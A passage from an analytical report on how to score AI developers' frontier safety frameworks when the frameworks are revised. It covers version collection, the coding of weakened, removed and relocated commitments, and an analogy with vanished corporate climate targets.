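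OpenAI released its explanation with the model, so it's weak evidence of what the framework meant beforehand. It's still useful to a scorer because it records OpenAI's reading on a known date. SB 53 encourages this kind of record by requiring a developer to summarise, no later than deployment, the steps it took to fulfil its framework for the new model. The fairest entry in a tally would be "disputed", with the total calculated both ways and the developer's explanation beside it.

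The law would also have let OpenAI rule out the critics' reading by publishing a version with the words about autonomy the day before the release. Calvin complained that OpenAI neither admitted that it hadn't followed its plan nor updated the plan first. Editing the framework afterwards could settle the meaning for future models but wouldn't decide the February case.

There is no clear public outcome. The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation, so outsiders can't tell whether a confidential one exists. Gallagher, writing no earlier than late March, reported no enforcement action and observed that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a model is released.

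By July, OpenAI's framework was in dispute again, this time over whether a model OpenAI had deployed internally met the definition of Critical, the level above High in cybersecurity. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), Calvin said it looked to him as if it did, and the founder of the Midas Project said a plain reading would support that view. Even a perfectly drafted safeguard rule wouldn't have resolved this dispute, because it was about whether the facts met a definition.

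### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish frameworks and follow them, but neither it nor SB 53 requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). RAISE therefore provides no audit of compliance with either version.

Illinois' SB 315 requires an audit every year from 2028. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor will check compliance with the act's section on frameworks. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the duty as creating, implementing, publishing and annually updating a framework. The audit would therefore most likely cover the framework as it stood during the year under audit, not the original. If a developer revised it five times that year, the auditor would need all the versions and their dates. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says that developers must provide all materials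 reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted ones, which should cover replaced versions.

An auditor could also give an independent view on a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, though perhaps many months after the release. But Gallagher doubts that audits will achieve much while developers write the standard they are audited against. Gallagher expects that Anthropic would probably pass an audit of its compliance framework because the company designed the document to be easy to satisfy.

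## Collecting the versions and coding what changed

To score a developer against both texts, a scorer needs every version of its framework, the date of each version, and a consistent way to decide which edits change a promise. Zhu did this for the twelve published frameworks and released the files, the coding rules and the coded rows, so readers can check any coding they doubt. The method has some weak spots that a scorer should know about before reusing it.

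### Collecting the files

The best place to start is the developer's own framework page and version history, then its announcement posts, and then the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages. Zhu used trackers maintained by others only to find candidate versions, and never inferred a version from a gap in the numbering. Trackers go out of date, as with METR's list of the twelve frameworks, which gives Anthropic's version as 2.2 even though Anthropic replaced it in February 2026. But they are useful as a cross-check. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* dates that version to 17 May 2024, and its *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* dates the next to 4 February 2025. Both dates match the list of past versions at the end of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which is version 3.0.

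The scorer should save each file exactly as the developer published it, along with its source and a hash. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string. The hash lets the scorer show later which text they used and check whether the file at the same address has changed.

Zhu found nine cases in which developers replaced a file without changing its label. Most of the changes were trivial. OpenAI changed some dashes and commas in June 2025, and Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname. A hash can't distinguish edits like these from substantive changes, so someone has to compare the texts.

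Meta's replacement of version 1.1 of its framework, which the Internet Archive had captured by 28 March 2025, was more serious. Meta deleted the words "most advanced" and "match or" from the statement of what the framework covers, so the framework no longer covered models that match the frontier without exceeding it. It also changed the trigger for a decision not to release from "a catastrophic outcome" to "a threat scenario". Meta kept the version number and published no account of the edit, so anyone who reports a score "against version 1.1" has to say which copy they mean. Zhu's text describes two of the nine replacements as material, but the itemised table lists both material changes in this one file.

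Archived copies show only that an edit happened between the last copy with the old text and the first copy with the new text. Downloading the frameworks often, especially on the day of a major release, narrows that gap.

Some versions are dated only by month. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) is labeled "Version 1 (February 2025)", and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is labeled "February 2026". Zhu's list dates the newer one 1 February, which looks like a placeholder. A scorer shouldn't use that date to decide which text governed something Microsoft did that month.

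The scorer should also save the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog, redline or announcement, and any companion documents, since a missing commitment may have moved into one of them.

### Splitting the text and tracing each commitment

Zhu counts a sentence as a commitment if the developer is its grammatical subject and it either contains a verb such as "will", "aim" or "may" or describes a practice in the present tense. Conditional sentences count. Definitions, descriptions of risks, other people's duties and reports of past evaluations don't. For example, Google DeepMind's sentence "We may also consider disclosing information to other external organisations" in version 3.0 is a commitment, but "The safety and security of frontier AI models is a global public good" is not.

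A literal reading of this rule would leave out capability thresholds, because a phrase like "Has been used to accelerate AI development" doesn't have the developer as its subject. Zhu codes thresholds anyway, and other scorers should too, since a threshold determines when the duties attached to it begin.

The scorer then assigns each commitment to one of nine categories. Six concern evidence about risk: what the developer will evaluate, when and against which threshold, by what method, with which outsiders, what it will publish, and what it must do after a given result. The other three are governance, security and mitigation. To trace a commitment, the scorer looks in the next version for the passage that covers the same category and object, even if it has been moved to another section or renumbered. After tracing every old commitment, the scorer reads the new version again for commitments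 that have no predecessor.

Scorers have to judge how finely to split the text into commitments, and their choice affects every total. One scorer might count a sentence that promises access to researchers and to governments as one commitment, while another counts it as two. If the developer drops only the promise to governments, the first scorer records one weakened commitment, and the second records one kept and one removed.

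### Dating the action

A company's actions on a single model can fall under different versions of its framework. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework dates from 4 February 2025, version 3.0 from 22 September 2025, and version 3.1 (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026) from 17 April 2026. Suppose the company finishes training a model on 10 September 2025, starts using it widely internally on 6 October, and releases it on 20 April 2026. Training then ends under version 2.0, internal use begins under version 3.0, and the release falls under version 3.1.

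The right date to check a commitment depends on what it governs. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind promised to approve a safety case (an argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable) before any large-scale internal deployment of a model that reached a threshold for speeding up AI research, and again before release. For misuse thresholds, such as help with cyberattacks, it required approval only before release. So a scorer would check the research promise on 6 October against version 3.0, and the misuse promise on 20 April against version 3.1.

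A few days can change which commitment applies. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind promised a further risk assessment for an upgraded model if the upgrade had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Version 3.1 added the condition that Google DeepMind must also believe the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. An upgrade with a material increase in performance therefore needed an assessment if it was released on 10 April 2026, but one released two weeks later needed an assessment only if the company held that belief.

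By Zhu's rules this looks like a weakening, and it would be easy to miss. The closest of the six items in the company's change list is "Included more detail on our risk management process". The summary in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, highlights earlier tracking of some risks and a higher security standard. Both are improvements, but neither would lead a reader to the new condition.

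The scorer also needs to know what the developer counts as a new model. Under version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind treats two model versions as the same model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A release marketed as a new model could therefore count as an upgrade, with lighter duties.

Outsiders usually know the release date but have to estimate the other dates. If the possible dates span two versions and the relevant wording differs between them, recording the range and leaving the item unresolved is better than picking a date.

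### What counts as a change

Zhu gives each commitment one of six outcomes, using a codebook frozen on 3 September 2026.

| Outcome | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Retained | Nothing material changed |
| Strengthened | The commitment binds more in at least one respect and less in none |
| Weakened | The commitment binds less in at least one respect |
| Removed | It has no counterpart in the new version or a companion document |
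| Relocated | It survives only in a companion document or a list of recommendations |
| Added | It has no predecessor in the old version |

Scoring removed and relocated commitments raises separate problems, but this step only requires labeling them. The frameworks contain clear examples of most of the six dimensions that make a change material.

| Dimension | Example of a weakening |
|---|---|
| Scope | Meta stops covering models that match the frontier without exceeding it |
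| Threshold or trigger | Google DeepMind rewrites its threshold for accelerating AI research |
| Actor | Google DeepMind replaces three named councils with an "appropriate governance function" |
| Strength | Google DeepMind's safety cases "will be updated" becomes "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Disclosure | (Invented) "We will publish the results" becomes "We will share the results with regulators" |
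| Consequence | OpenAI allows itself to adjust safeguards if a rival releases a comparably risky system without them |

Zhu considered counting every edit, but that would give a corrected typo the same weight as a dropped safeguard. Looking only at the strength of the verbs would miss most of the material changes Zhu found, which affect things like what a commitment covers, who is responsible or what a test result leads to.

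For strength, the codebook has a ladder with four rungs:

1. "must", "will", "commit to", or a present-tense description of a practice
2. "intend to", "aim to", "expect to"
3. "may", "could", "consider"
4. "recommend", "encourage"

Moving down a rung counts as a weakening. The present tense is on the top rung, so "We test every model before release" binds as much as "We will test every model before release", and switching between them isn't material. This is reasonable because readers take such sentences in a policy document as standing promises, although a company could insist that it was only describing what it did at the time.

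Whether deleting an item from a list counts as a material change depends on the word that introduces the list. Suppose a developer writes "We will test for severe risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons" and later deletes biological weapons. The scorer records a weakening, because "including" commits the developer to every item named, even if the list isn't complete. If the sentence had said "such as", "for example" or "e.g.", the items would only have been illustrations, and deleting one wouldn't be material.

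The rule follows a convention from legal drafting, but the people who write frameworks may not choose between "including" and "such as" as carefully as a lawyer would. Still, it makes scorers notice small words that matter. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind said that it would consider the risk from a model that had reached a threshold to be acceptable "if, for example" certain conditions on safeguards and security were met. Version 3.1 deleted "for example", which strengthens the commitment because the conditions now read as the whole test.

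### When a change goes both ways

If a revision loosens a commitment in one respect and tightens it in another, Zhu codes it as weakened and flags it as mixed. Suppose a developer promises to test for two risks every six months, then changes this to four risks every twelve months. If it tests for all four after nine months, it has kept the new promise and broken the old one. A scorer looking for actions that a revision made permissible has to check this commitment, even though testing for more risks is an improvement. Coding the change by its net effect would mean deciding whether twice as many risks make up for half the frequency, and careful scorers could easily disagree. It would also let a developer hide a loosening by adding an easy improvement to the same sentence.

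But the label is one-sided, because the same change strengthens the commitment just as much. A developer that makes a sensible trade and ends up with a framework most experts prefer is still marked down. Google DeepMind's move from "large scale" to "high-risk" internal deployments in version 3.1 may be an example. Large but harmless internal uses no longer need an approved safety case, while small but dangerous ones now do. The label also depends on how the scorer splits the text. If the scorer treats the frequency and the list of risks in the invented example as separate commitments, one gets weaker, the other gets stronger, and neither change is mixed.

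The rule affects the size of the headline result more than its direction. Of the 306 changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced, 54 are flagged as mixed. Even if all 54 counted as strengthenings, 177 changes, or 58%, would still be weakenings, compared with 75% under Zhu's rule. The rule works well for finding commitments to check against conduct, but a description of how a framework has evolved should put mixed changes in a separate column.

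### Four codings

| Developer and revision | Old wording | New wording | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | "Can or has been used" to speed up AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "Has been used", with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Weakened |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | "Every six months, we will have an explicit discussion" of improvements | "At least every twelve months, we will have an explicit discussion" | Weakened |
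| OpenAI, beta to version 2 | "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases" | A discretionary clause on third-party evaluation | Weakened |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | "we may engage relevant and appropriate external actors, including governments" | "we may engage relevant external actors, including governments" | Retained |

Zhu's first coding is right, but the reason for it is debatable. Zhu codes the threshold as weakened because it lost its number, although that number followed "e.g.", which the codebook treats as introducing an illustration. Zhu could reply that the codebook exempts only examples whose loss leaves the rule unchanged, and that without "2x" an outsider can't tell what "substantially" means. The new baseline doesn't support Zhu's coding much, since "historical rates" could be slower than those of 2020–2024, which would make the threshold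 easier to reach.

The deletion of "Can or" is a stronger reason. Under version 2.0, a model crossed the threshold once it could speed up AI progress that much. Version 3.0 moves the crossing to after somebody has used the model to do so, so the duties start later. Version 3.1 keeps the new wording.

Microsoft's change is the simplest to code. The verb is still "will", but the time limit has doubled, so a discussion nine months after the previous one would breach the old wording but satisfy the new. In its changelog, Microsoft describes this as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". California's law and the European code both use annual reviews, so Microsoft probably lowered its promise to the legal minimum.

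In the OpenAI case, the code depended on which clause of version 2 the commitment was matched to. Zhu first coded the commitment as removed, because version 2 has no sentence about external research or government access. Zhu changed the code to weakened after all three repeat codings matched the commitment to the clause on third-party evaluation. Releasing a model without enabling any government access would have breached the beta wording but would not breach version 2. OpenAI's list of twelve changes doesn't mention this difference.

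In the last row, Google DeepMind deleted "and appropriate" from a sentence that already began "Where appropriate". The verb, the actors and the purpose did not change, so the commitment is retained. Deleting "including governments" would have been a material change, but it couldn't have affected any score, because the company could hardly breach a sentence that says only that it "may" engage outsiders.

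### What the twelve revisions contain

Zhu traced twelve of the nineteen revisions between labelled versions. The coding sheet has 710 rows, of which 173 are commitments that developers added. Of the about 537 commitments that already existed, 306 changed materially. Developers weakened, removed or relocated 230 of those 306 (75%, 95% confidence interval 70% to 80%).

The 75% is a share of the changes. Of all existing commitments, about 43% were loosened, and roughly the same proportion didn't change materially.

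No single company accounts for the pattern. The share stays between 67% and 78% when any one developer is left out, and is lowest without Anthropic. Nine of the twelve revisions contain more weakenings than strengthenings. The exceptions are Google DeepMind's move to version 3.1, Meta's second version, and an xAI revision that changed only four existing commitments. Zhu doesn't compare these results with other industries, so it's unclear whether 75% is high for voluntary standards.

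Companies often removed the numbers from their thresholds, which made them harder to score. xAI had said it would accept the risk of deploying a system if its dishonesty rate was "less than 1 out of 2" on the MASK benchmark. In June 2026 it replaced this with general language about acceptable risk. Naver had aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, and sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. It dropped both figures in favour of assessments before and after launch.

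Zhu mainly asked how much of this a reader could learn from the developer's own account of each revision. A material change is *announced* if a reader could learn from the account which commitment changed and in what direction, *partially announced* if the account names the commitment or its type but not the direction or substance, and *silent* otherwise. Microsoft's "adjusting" is a partial announcement. So is Google DeepMind's statement that it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions, which would mislead most readers about the definition in the table. OpenAI's change to external access is silent.

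Eight of the twelve revisions have an account (xAI published none for its four), and together they contain 392 material changes, counting additions. Of these, 140 are announced, 134 partially announced and 118 silent. Zhu reports two rates:

- **Strict:** (118 + 134) / 392 = 64% of changes that the account doesn't fully identify
- **Lenient:** 118 / 392 = 30% of changes that the account doesn't point to at all

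A scorer who relies only on changelogs and announcements would learn exactly what changed in about a third of cases. The rates also depend on how finely the scorer splits the text, because an account can mention a topic once without identifying each commitment that changed under it. When Zhu grouped the changes by section, and counted a section as announced if the account identified any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

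On the strict reading, developers' accounts did not fully identify 130 of 187 weakenings (70%) and 28 of 54 strengthenings (52%). On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers pointed to loosened commitments about as often as tightened ones, but were more likely to leave out the direction of the change when a commitment had been loosened.

Zhu's significance test for the strict gap gives p = 0.022. That is probably too low, because the test treats every change as independent when changes in the same revision share an author and a changelog. The gap is in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions. If each revision counts as one observation, a split at least that lopsided would happen by chance about 7% of the time. Zhu also stresses that a silent change isn't evidence that anybody meant to hide it.

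More detailed accounts of changes may help. The strict rate was 86% for Microsoft's revision, where a list of six items covered 21 material changes, and 57% for OpenAI's, where twelve items covered 42. Length made little difference. Zhu also traced Anthropic's move from version 3.0 to 3.1, for which Anthropic published a redline (a copy with every edit marked). The redline showed all five material changes, two of which couldn't be identified from the changelog and version history alone. Even with the redline, somebody had to judge whether those two changes made the commitments stricter or looser.

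### How far to trust the coding

A language model from Anthropic's Claude family did the first pass of coding. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and checked a sample of 45 from the rest, changing one. Every row quotes the old and new text, and Zhu verified all the quotations against the stored files, which shows that the passages are real but not that the codes are right.

To test the codes, Zhu had the model repeat the whole job three times without seeing the earlier answers, and re-examined the 249 rows where any repeat disagreed. New instances of the model then coded those 249 rows again, also blind, and two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty rows. Zhu reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.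 Krippendorff considers 0.667 the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

| Comparison | Material or not | Outcome | Announced, partial or silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three repeats with each other | 0.92–0.94 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.76–0.80 |
| The three repeats with the final codes | 0.94–0.95 | 0.91–0.92 | 0.70–0.71 |
| Blind recoding of the 249 disputed rows | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Two other Claude models, fifty rows | 0.94 and 1.00 | 0.92 and 0.92 | 0.59 and 0.60 |

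The alpha of 0.43 is low mostly because nearly all the disputed rows were material, which made chance agreement very high. The coders agreed on 93% of those rows.

The finding that most changes are weakenings depends on the first two columns, where agreement is good. On the fifty-row sample, the two other models put the weakening share at 78% and 77%, compared with 85% under Zhu's codes. The finding about silent changes depends on the last column, where agreement is much weaker. The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, because many rows moved from silent to partially announced. The strict rate, which counts both kinds, only fell from 67% to 64%. The strict rate of about two-thirds is therefore fairly stable, but the 30% depends on how one person separated silent changes from partially announced ones.

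All the independent coders were language models, so their agreement shows that similar models apply the codebook similarly, but not that a person would. Anthropic makes these models, and its own two traced revisions account for 117 of the 306 changes. There's no obvious sign that this made the coding lenient, since 103 of those 117 were coded as weakenings, but a model from another company would have been an easy extra check.

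Zhu also wrote the codebook alone, settled the disagreements, and had a hypothesis about the result. The corrections mostly favoured the developers, which is somewhat reassuring, but Zhu made those too. Zhu has released the fifty-row sample with its instructions, so two people with no stake in the outcome could code it by hand.

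## Scoring commitments that were removed, moved or never triggered

When a developer removes a commitment instead of weakening it, the new text has no sentence that a scorer can compare with what the company did, so the scorer has to decide whether to keep the commitment in the tally. Zhu found that developers removed 31 of about 360 existing commitments in the eight revisions with a published account, and that those accounts didn't fully identify 23 of the 31. Someone who lists a company's promises from its current text and changelog will leave out most of the removed ones without deciding to.

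### Four ways to count a deleted promise

Suppose a developer publishes ten promises in January, all due in December. At the end of April it deletes three. It keeps six of the remaining seven and breaks one.

| Treatment of the three deleted promises | Score | What the scorer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as broken | 6 of 10 (60%) | The developer would have broken all three |
| Drop them from the count | 6 of 7 (86%) | The developer would have kept them as often as the other seven |
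| Count them as kept until removal | 9 of 10 (90%) | A promise matters only while it is in the text |
| Report them separately | 6 kept, 1 broken, 3 removed | Nothing |

Counting deleted commitments as broken makes the score too low if the developer would have kept any of them. It also treats a developer that deletes an obsolete commitment the same as one that ignores a commitment it still has. But it prevents developers from improving their scores by deleting commitments.

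Counting the deleted promises as kept is accurate in a narrow sense, since the developer never broke them while they were in force. But this method gives the highest score of the four, and the developer could have raised it to ten out of ten by also deleting the promise it broke. A more careful version weights each promise by how long it was in force. Each deleted promise lasted four of the twelve months, so it counts as a third of a promise, and the score becomes 7 of 8, or 88%. That is close to the score from dropping the deleted promises, because both methods assume that a deletion gives no information about the promise.

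Reporting the deleted promises separately is the best default. It doesn't give a single overall score, but it shows that the score would have been between 60% and 90% if the developer had deleted nothing.

### When dropping them is harmless

Dropping deleted promises looks neutral, but it's only neutral if the developer would have kept them at the same rate as the others. Let *n* be the number of promises, *r* the number removed, *s* the share kept among those that remain, and *q* the share of the removed promises that the developer would have kept. The score for all the promises would be ((*n* − *r*) × *s* + *r* × *q*) / *n*, so dropping the removed ones overstates it by:

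(*r* / *n*) × (*s* − *q*)

If the developer would have kept one of the three deleted promises, the full score is 7 of 10, or 70%. Leaving them out of the score gives 86%, which is 16 points too high. If the developer had picked the promises to delete at random, *s* and *q* would be about the same on average, and the error would be close to zero however many it deleted. Medical trials have the same problem when patients leave because the drug isn't working, since the patients who stay make the drug look better than it is.

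Developers don't remove commitments at random. A company knows better than outsiders which promises are becoming hard to keep, and it has little reason to delete one that it keeps easily. The bias can also go the other way if a company removes promises because it has fulfilled them, as Anthropic did with its red-teaming goal. A scorer should count those as kept.

Measuring *q* is hard for safety frameworks, because nobody can observe what a company would have done about a promise it deleted. It is easier for climate targets, because companies often keep reporting their emissions after they stop mentioning the target.

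### The climate targets that vanished

Finnair, Finland's national airline, had an emissions target for 2020. When 2020 came, its financial statements didn't mention the target. Finnair had instead set two new ones, to roughly halve emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

Many other companies did something similar. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies with targets for 2020, using their reports to CDP, the largest source of corporate climate disclosures. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of a company's direct emissions or most of the emissions from its purchased energy. It counted a target as "disappeared" if the company stopped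 reporting on it before the final results were due, without having achieved it.

| Outcome | Companies | Share of all 1,041 | Share if the vanished targets are dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 61% | 88% |
| Failed | 88 | 8% | 12% |
| Disappeared | 320 | 31% | – |

The success rate is therefore 61% or 88%, depending only on how the scorer counts the vanished targets. A commentary published by the NewClimate Institute groups the companies that missed their targets with those that abandoned them, 400 in total, which is close to counting every vanished target as broken.

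Jiang and colleagues could check this for some of the 320. For companies with an absolute target (a cut in total emissions, not in emissions per unit of output), they compared reported 2020 emissions with the abandoned target and found that 63.2% would have missed it. If the same share applies to all 320, about 118 would have succeeded, and the overall success rate would be 72%. Dropping the vanished targets would then overstate the success rate by 16 points, and counting them all as failures would understate it by 11.

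The 72% is a rough estimate. Companies with other kinds of target may have done better or worse, and some might have tried harder if they had kept the target. Some companies replaced their vanished targets with more ambitious ones, so not every disappearance was an attempt to hide a failure. As a group, the companies whose targets vanished cut emissions about as much as those that achieved their targets, but they had been behind schedule more often in earlier years. The pandemic explains little of the disappearances, since only 15% of these companies dropped their target in 2020.

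Dropping the vanished targets also changes how sectors rank. Among utilities, 31 companies achieved their targets, two failed and 18 let them disappear. In health care, the figures were 42, three and 14. The success rate is 94% for utilities and 93% for health care without the vanished targets, but 61% and 71% when they are included in the denominator. A ranking of AI developers could change in the same way if one deletes more promises than another.

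The most worrying finding for AI policy is that targets disappeared more often in countries that require companies to disclose environmental information (34%) than in countries that don't (22%). The researchers suggest that companies under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target quietly than to miss it. They also say that achievements reported without such rules may be less reliable, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause. But California's law on AI frameworks creates a similar incentive, because it penalises companies for breaching commitments and allows them to delete those commitments.

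The researchers found no media coverage of the targets that disappeared, and coverage of only three of the 88 failures, all at companies that had admitted failing. A tally that leaves out deleted promises would likewise penalize developers most when they keep a promise in place and report missing it.

The study is better evidence about the direction of the bias than about its size in AI, because many safety promises lack the number and date that a climate target has.

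### Promises that were never triggered

Some deleted promises could not have been broken, because their conditions were never met before the deletion. Counting untriggered promises as kept inflates the score. Suppose a developer has made twenty promises, only four have been triggered, and it kept three of those, for a score of 75%. Counting the other sixteen as kept would raise the score to 95%, and the developer could raise it further by adding promises about unlikely emergencies. Scorers should leave untriggered promises out of the percentage and report their number beside it.

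The scorer should take the trigger from the wording in force, not from the developer's announcement. For example, version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) said that the company would treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it couldn't show that the model was far enough below it. Version 2.2 kept this rule and was in force when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic applied the safeguards of ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, to that model as a precaution, without having definitely determined that it needed them. A scorer who waits for a definite finding would mark the ASL-3 duties as untriggered, although failing to rule out the risk was enough to trigger them.

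Anthropic, for example, removed its commitment to delete model weights before anything had triggered it. In version 1.0, Anthropic said that if a model passed the next safety level during training, it would lock down the weights and call senior staff together to decide whether to delete them. By version 2.2 this had become a firm promise, "In the security context, we will delete model weights", as a last resort for a model that the company couldn't protect well enough. Version 3.0 has no equivalent commitment. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was moving to more realistic commitments, but didn't mention deletion.

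The promise's condition was apparently never met. Claude Opus 4 was the first Anthropic model to trigger ASL-3 protections, and Anthropic had them in place when it released the model. So the right code is "removed before trigger", which counts as neither kept nor broken under any version of the text. But the scorer should keep watching for the old condition. If Anthropic later keeps the weights of a model it can't secure, that would breach the version 2.2 wording but not the text in force.

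The scorer also has to say which version this commitment began in. If it began in version 1.0, the original text required only a decision about deletion, so deciding to keep the weights would satisfy it. It's more sensible to treat the firm promise to delete as a new commitment with its own original text, because only that promise rules out keeping the weights.

### Promises removed around the time they fell due

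Deleting a promise that has already come due shouldn't affect its score. Anthropic's three-day overrun under version 1.0 is still a breach even though version 2.0 doubled the interval. Promises with unclear due dates are harder to score.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, around the time it reached the third. But version 1.0 words this promise in several ways that require slightly different things.

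| Wording in version 1.0 | What Anthropic owed | When |
|---|---|---|
| "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3" | The level itself, which a footnote defines primarily as a set of safety measures | On reaching ASL-3 |
| "We commit to define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models" | Tests | Before training continued past the point that triggered the ASL-3 evaluations |
| "develop a definition of ASL-4 capabilities along with warning sign evaluation protocols" | A description of dangerous capabilities, and tests for them | The same point in training |

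The promise was gone by 31 March 2025. Version 2.1, which took effect that day, replaced it with a commitment to reconsider the whole list of capability thresholds whenever Anthropic upgraded its safeguards. When Obsolete asked about the old promise, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 less than two months after version 2.1 took effect.

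By then Anthropic had delivered part of what it had promised. Its policy set out capability thresholds that Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 safeguards, such as the ability to substantially help a state's weapons programme. Anthropic had also tested Opus 4 and concluded that the model didn't need ASL-4. But the policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests that version 1.0 had described, and Anthropic had left most of the content of the ASL-4 safeguards to "a future update". Williams and Freund say the ASL-4 standards were never clearly defined, and version 3.0 no longer mentions them.

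Against the original text, then, one promise becomes three results:

- **Capabilities:** kept.
- **Safeguards:** broken, if "define ASL-4" includes the safety measures, as the footnote suggests.
- **Tests:** disputed, because Anthropic had tests but didn't set them out in the policy.

Scoring against the text in force gives a different result. From version 2.1 onwards, Anthropic had to describe the safeguards for a threshold only before it trained or deployed a model that reached that threshold. Anthropic judged that Opus 4 did not reach the ASL-4 thresholds, so this duty had not been triggered. The revision had postponed a commitment that was about to fall due, possibly for years.

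Outsiders can't tell for certain whether Anthropic deleted the promise before it fell due. On the loosest wording, it fell due when Anthropic reached ASL-3, which became public only with the release in May. On the stricter wordings, it fell due during training, when the ASL-3 evaluations were triggered, and Anthropic may have passed that point before 31 March. If so, and if version 2.0 still contained the promise, as the replacement in version 2.1 implies, any failure would breach both the original and the text in force. If Anthropic passed that point later, any failure would breach only the original. The scorer should record the result against the text in force as unresolved.

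### Promises that move to another document

A commitment that has been moved still exists, so a scorer who counts it as removed makes the developer look worse than it is. But commitments often change when they are moved.

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to develop plans to audit its security programme and to share the findings with management. It expected the audits to include independent checks of its risk assessments, sampling to see whether controls worked, and testing by "industry-renowned" red-teamers. Anthropic dropped this passage in version 3.0. In the July 2026 version of its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document written to satisfy California's law, Anthropic states that security controls "are regularly tested and independently reviewed to ensure effectiveness" and lists methods such as penetration testing and third-party risk assessments.

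Zhu first coded the audits as removed, then changed the code to relocated after all three repeat codings found the passage in the compliance document. The change seems right, but the new code doesn't record the loss of detail. The passage no longer mentions sampling, the standing of the red-teamers or reports to management. However, the compliance document has a clearer claim to be legally binding than the policy the audits came from. A scorer should give a relocated promise two codes, one for the move and one for any change in its terms, and score later conduct against the wording in the new document.

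This only works if the scorer can read the new document as it stood on the date of the change. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's main policy took effect on 24 February 2026, when the compliance framework was in its first version, dated 19 December 2025. Anthropic has since withdrawn that version and the next two, so the earliest one that Zhu could read is from 24 July. Nobody can check from the public record whether the framework contained the audit passage when Anthropic dropped it from the main policy.

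The changelog entries for the three later versions describe changes to risk thresholds and terminology, and none mentions the security section. If the changelog is complete, the audit passage has probably been in the text since December. But developers often omit material changes from such accounts, so the changelog is a weak basis for a firm code.

"Relocated, unverified from 24 February to 24 July 2026" would be a fair entry. Suppose Anthropic had gone without any independent review of its security in those five months. It would have breached the text in force if the passage was already in the compliance document, but might have breached nothing if it wasn't. The scorer should therefore report both results. A dated copy from someone who downloaded an earlier version would settle the question, so scorers have good reason to archive companion documents as carefully as the frameworks.

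Zhu's codebook also uses "relocated" for promises that survive only as recommendations. For example, Williams and Freund explain that version 3.0 moved the demanding standard for protecting model weights against theft by states into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it will "strive to advance" these recommendations but doesn't commit to meeting them on its own. A company can hardly breach its own recommendations to an industry, so a count against the text in force should treat these promises as removed.

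### A different instrument in its place

Sometimes a developer replaces a promise with something else that serves a similar purpose. In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to evaluate its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", including during training. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that a model would have needed without improvements in training methods. Version 2.0 kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the three-month interval to six, which *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on that revision, called weaker than the original. Version 3.0 dropped the fourfold trigger and introduced Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from Anthropic's models every three to six months.

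Zhu first coded the trigger as removed, then changed the code to weakened because two of the three repeat codings treated the schedule for Risk Reports as its counterpart. Both codes are defensible. The old and new rules both determine when Anthropic must examine its models thoroughly, but the old one depended mainly on how much more capable the models had become, while the new one depends on the calendar.

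Suppose Anthropic publishes a Risk Report and two weeks later trains a model with five times the effective compute of the last one it assessed. Version 2.2 would require a comprehensive assessment, but under the reporting schedule alone Anthropic could wait up to six months. The new rule can require more when no model has improved much, because a report is still due. The reports are also public and cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

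A scorer using the original text shouldn't count the replacement as compliance with the old promise. They should ask whether Anthropic assessed its models after each fourfold jump in effective compute, and use the reporting schedule only when scoring the text in force. Outsiders can check whether a Risk Report is late, but it is nearly impossible for them to tell whether Anthropic did an assessment after each jump. Anthropic measures effective compute from its models' capabilities, for example their prediction errors on a test set, and outsiders don't have those measurements. Unless Anthropic discloses the jumps, the old promise should be marked "trigger unknown" and left out of the percentage.

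## Testing whether a weakening came ahead of a breach

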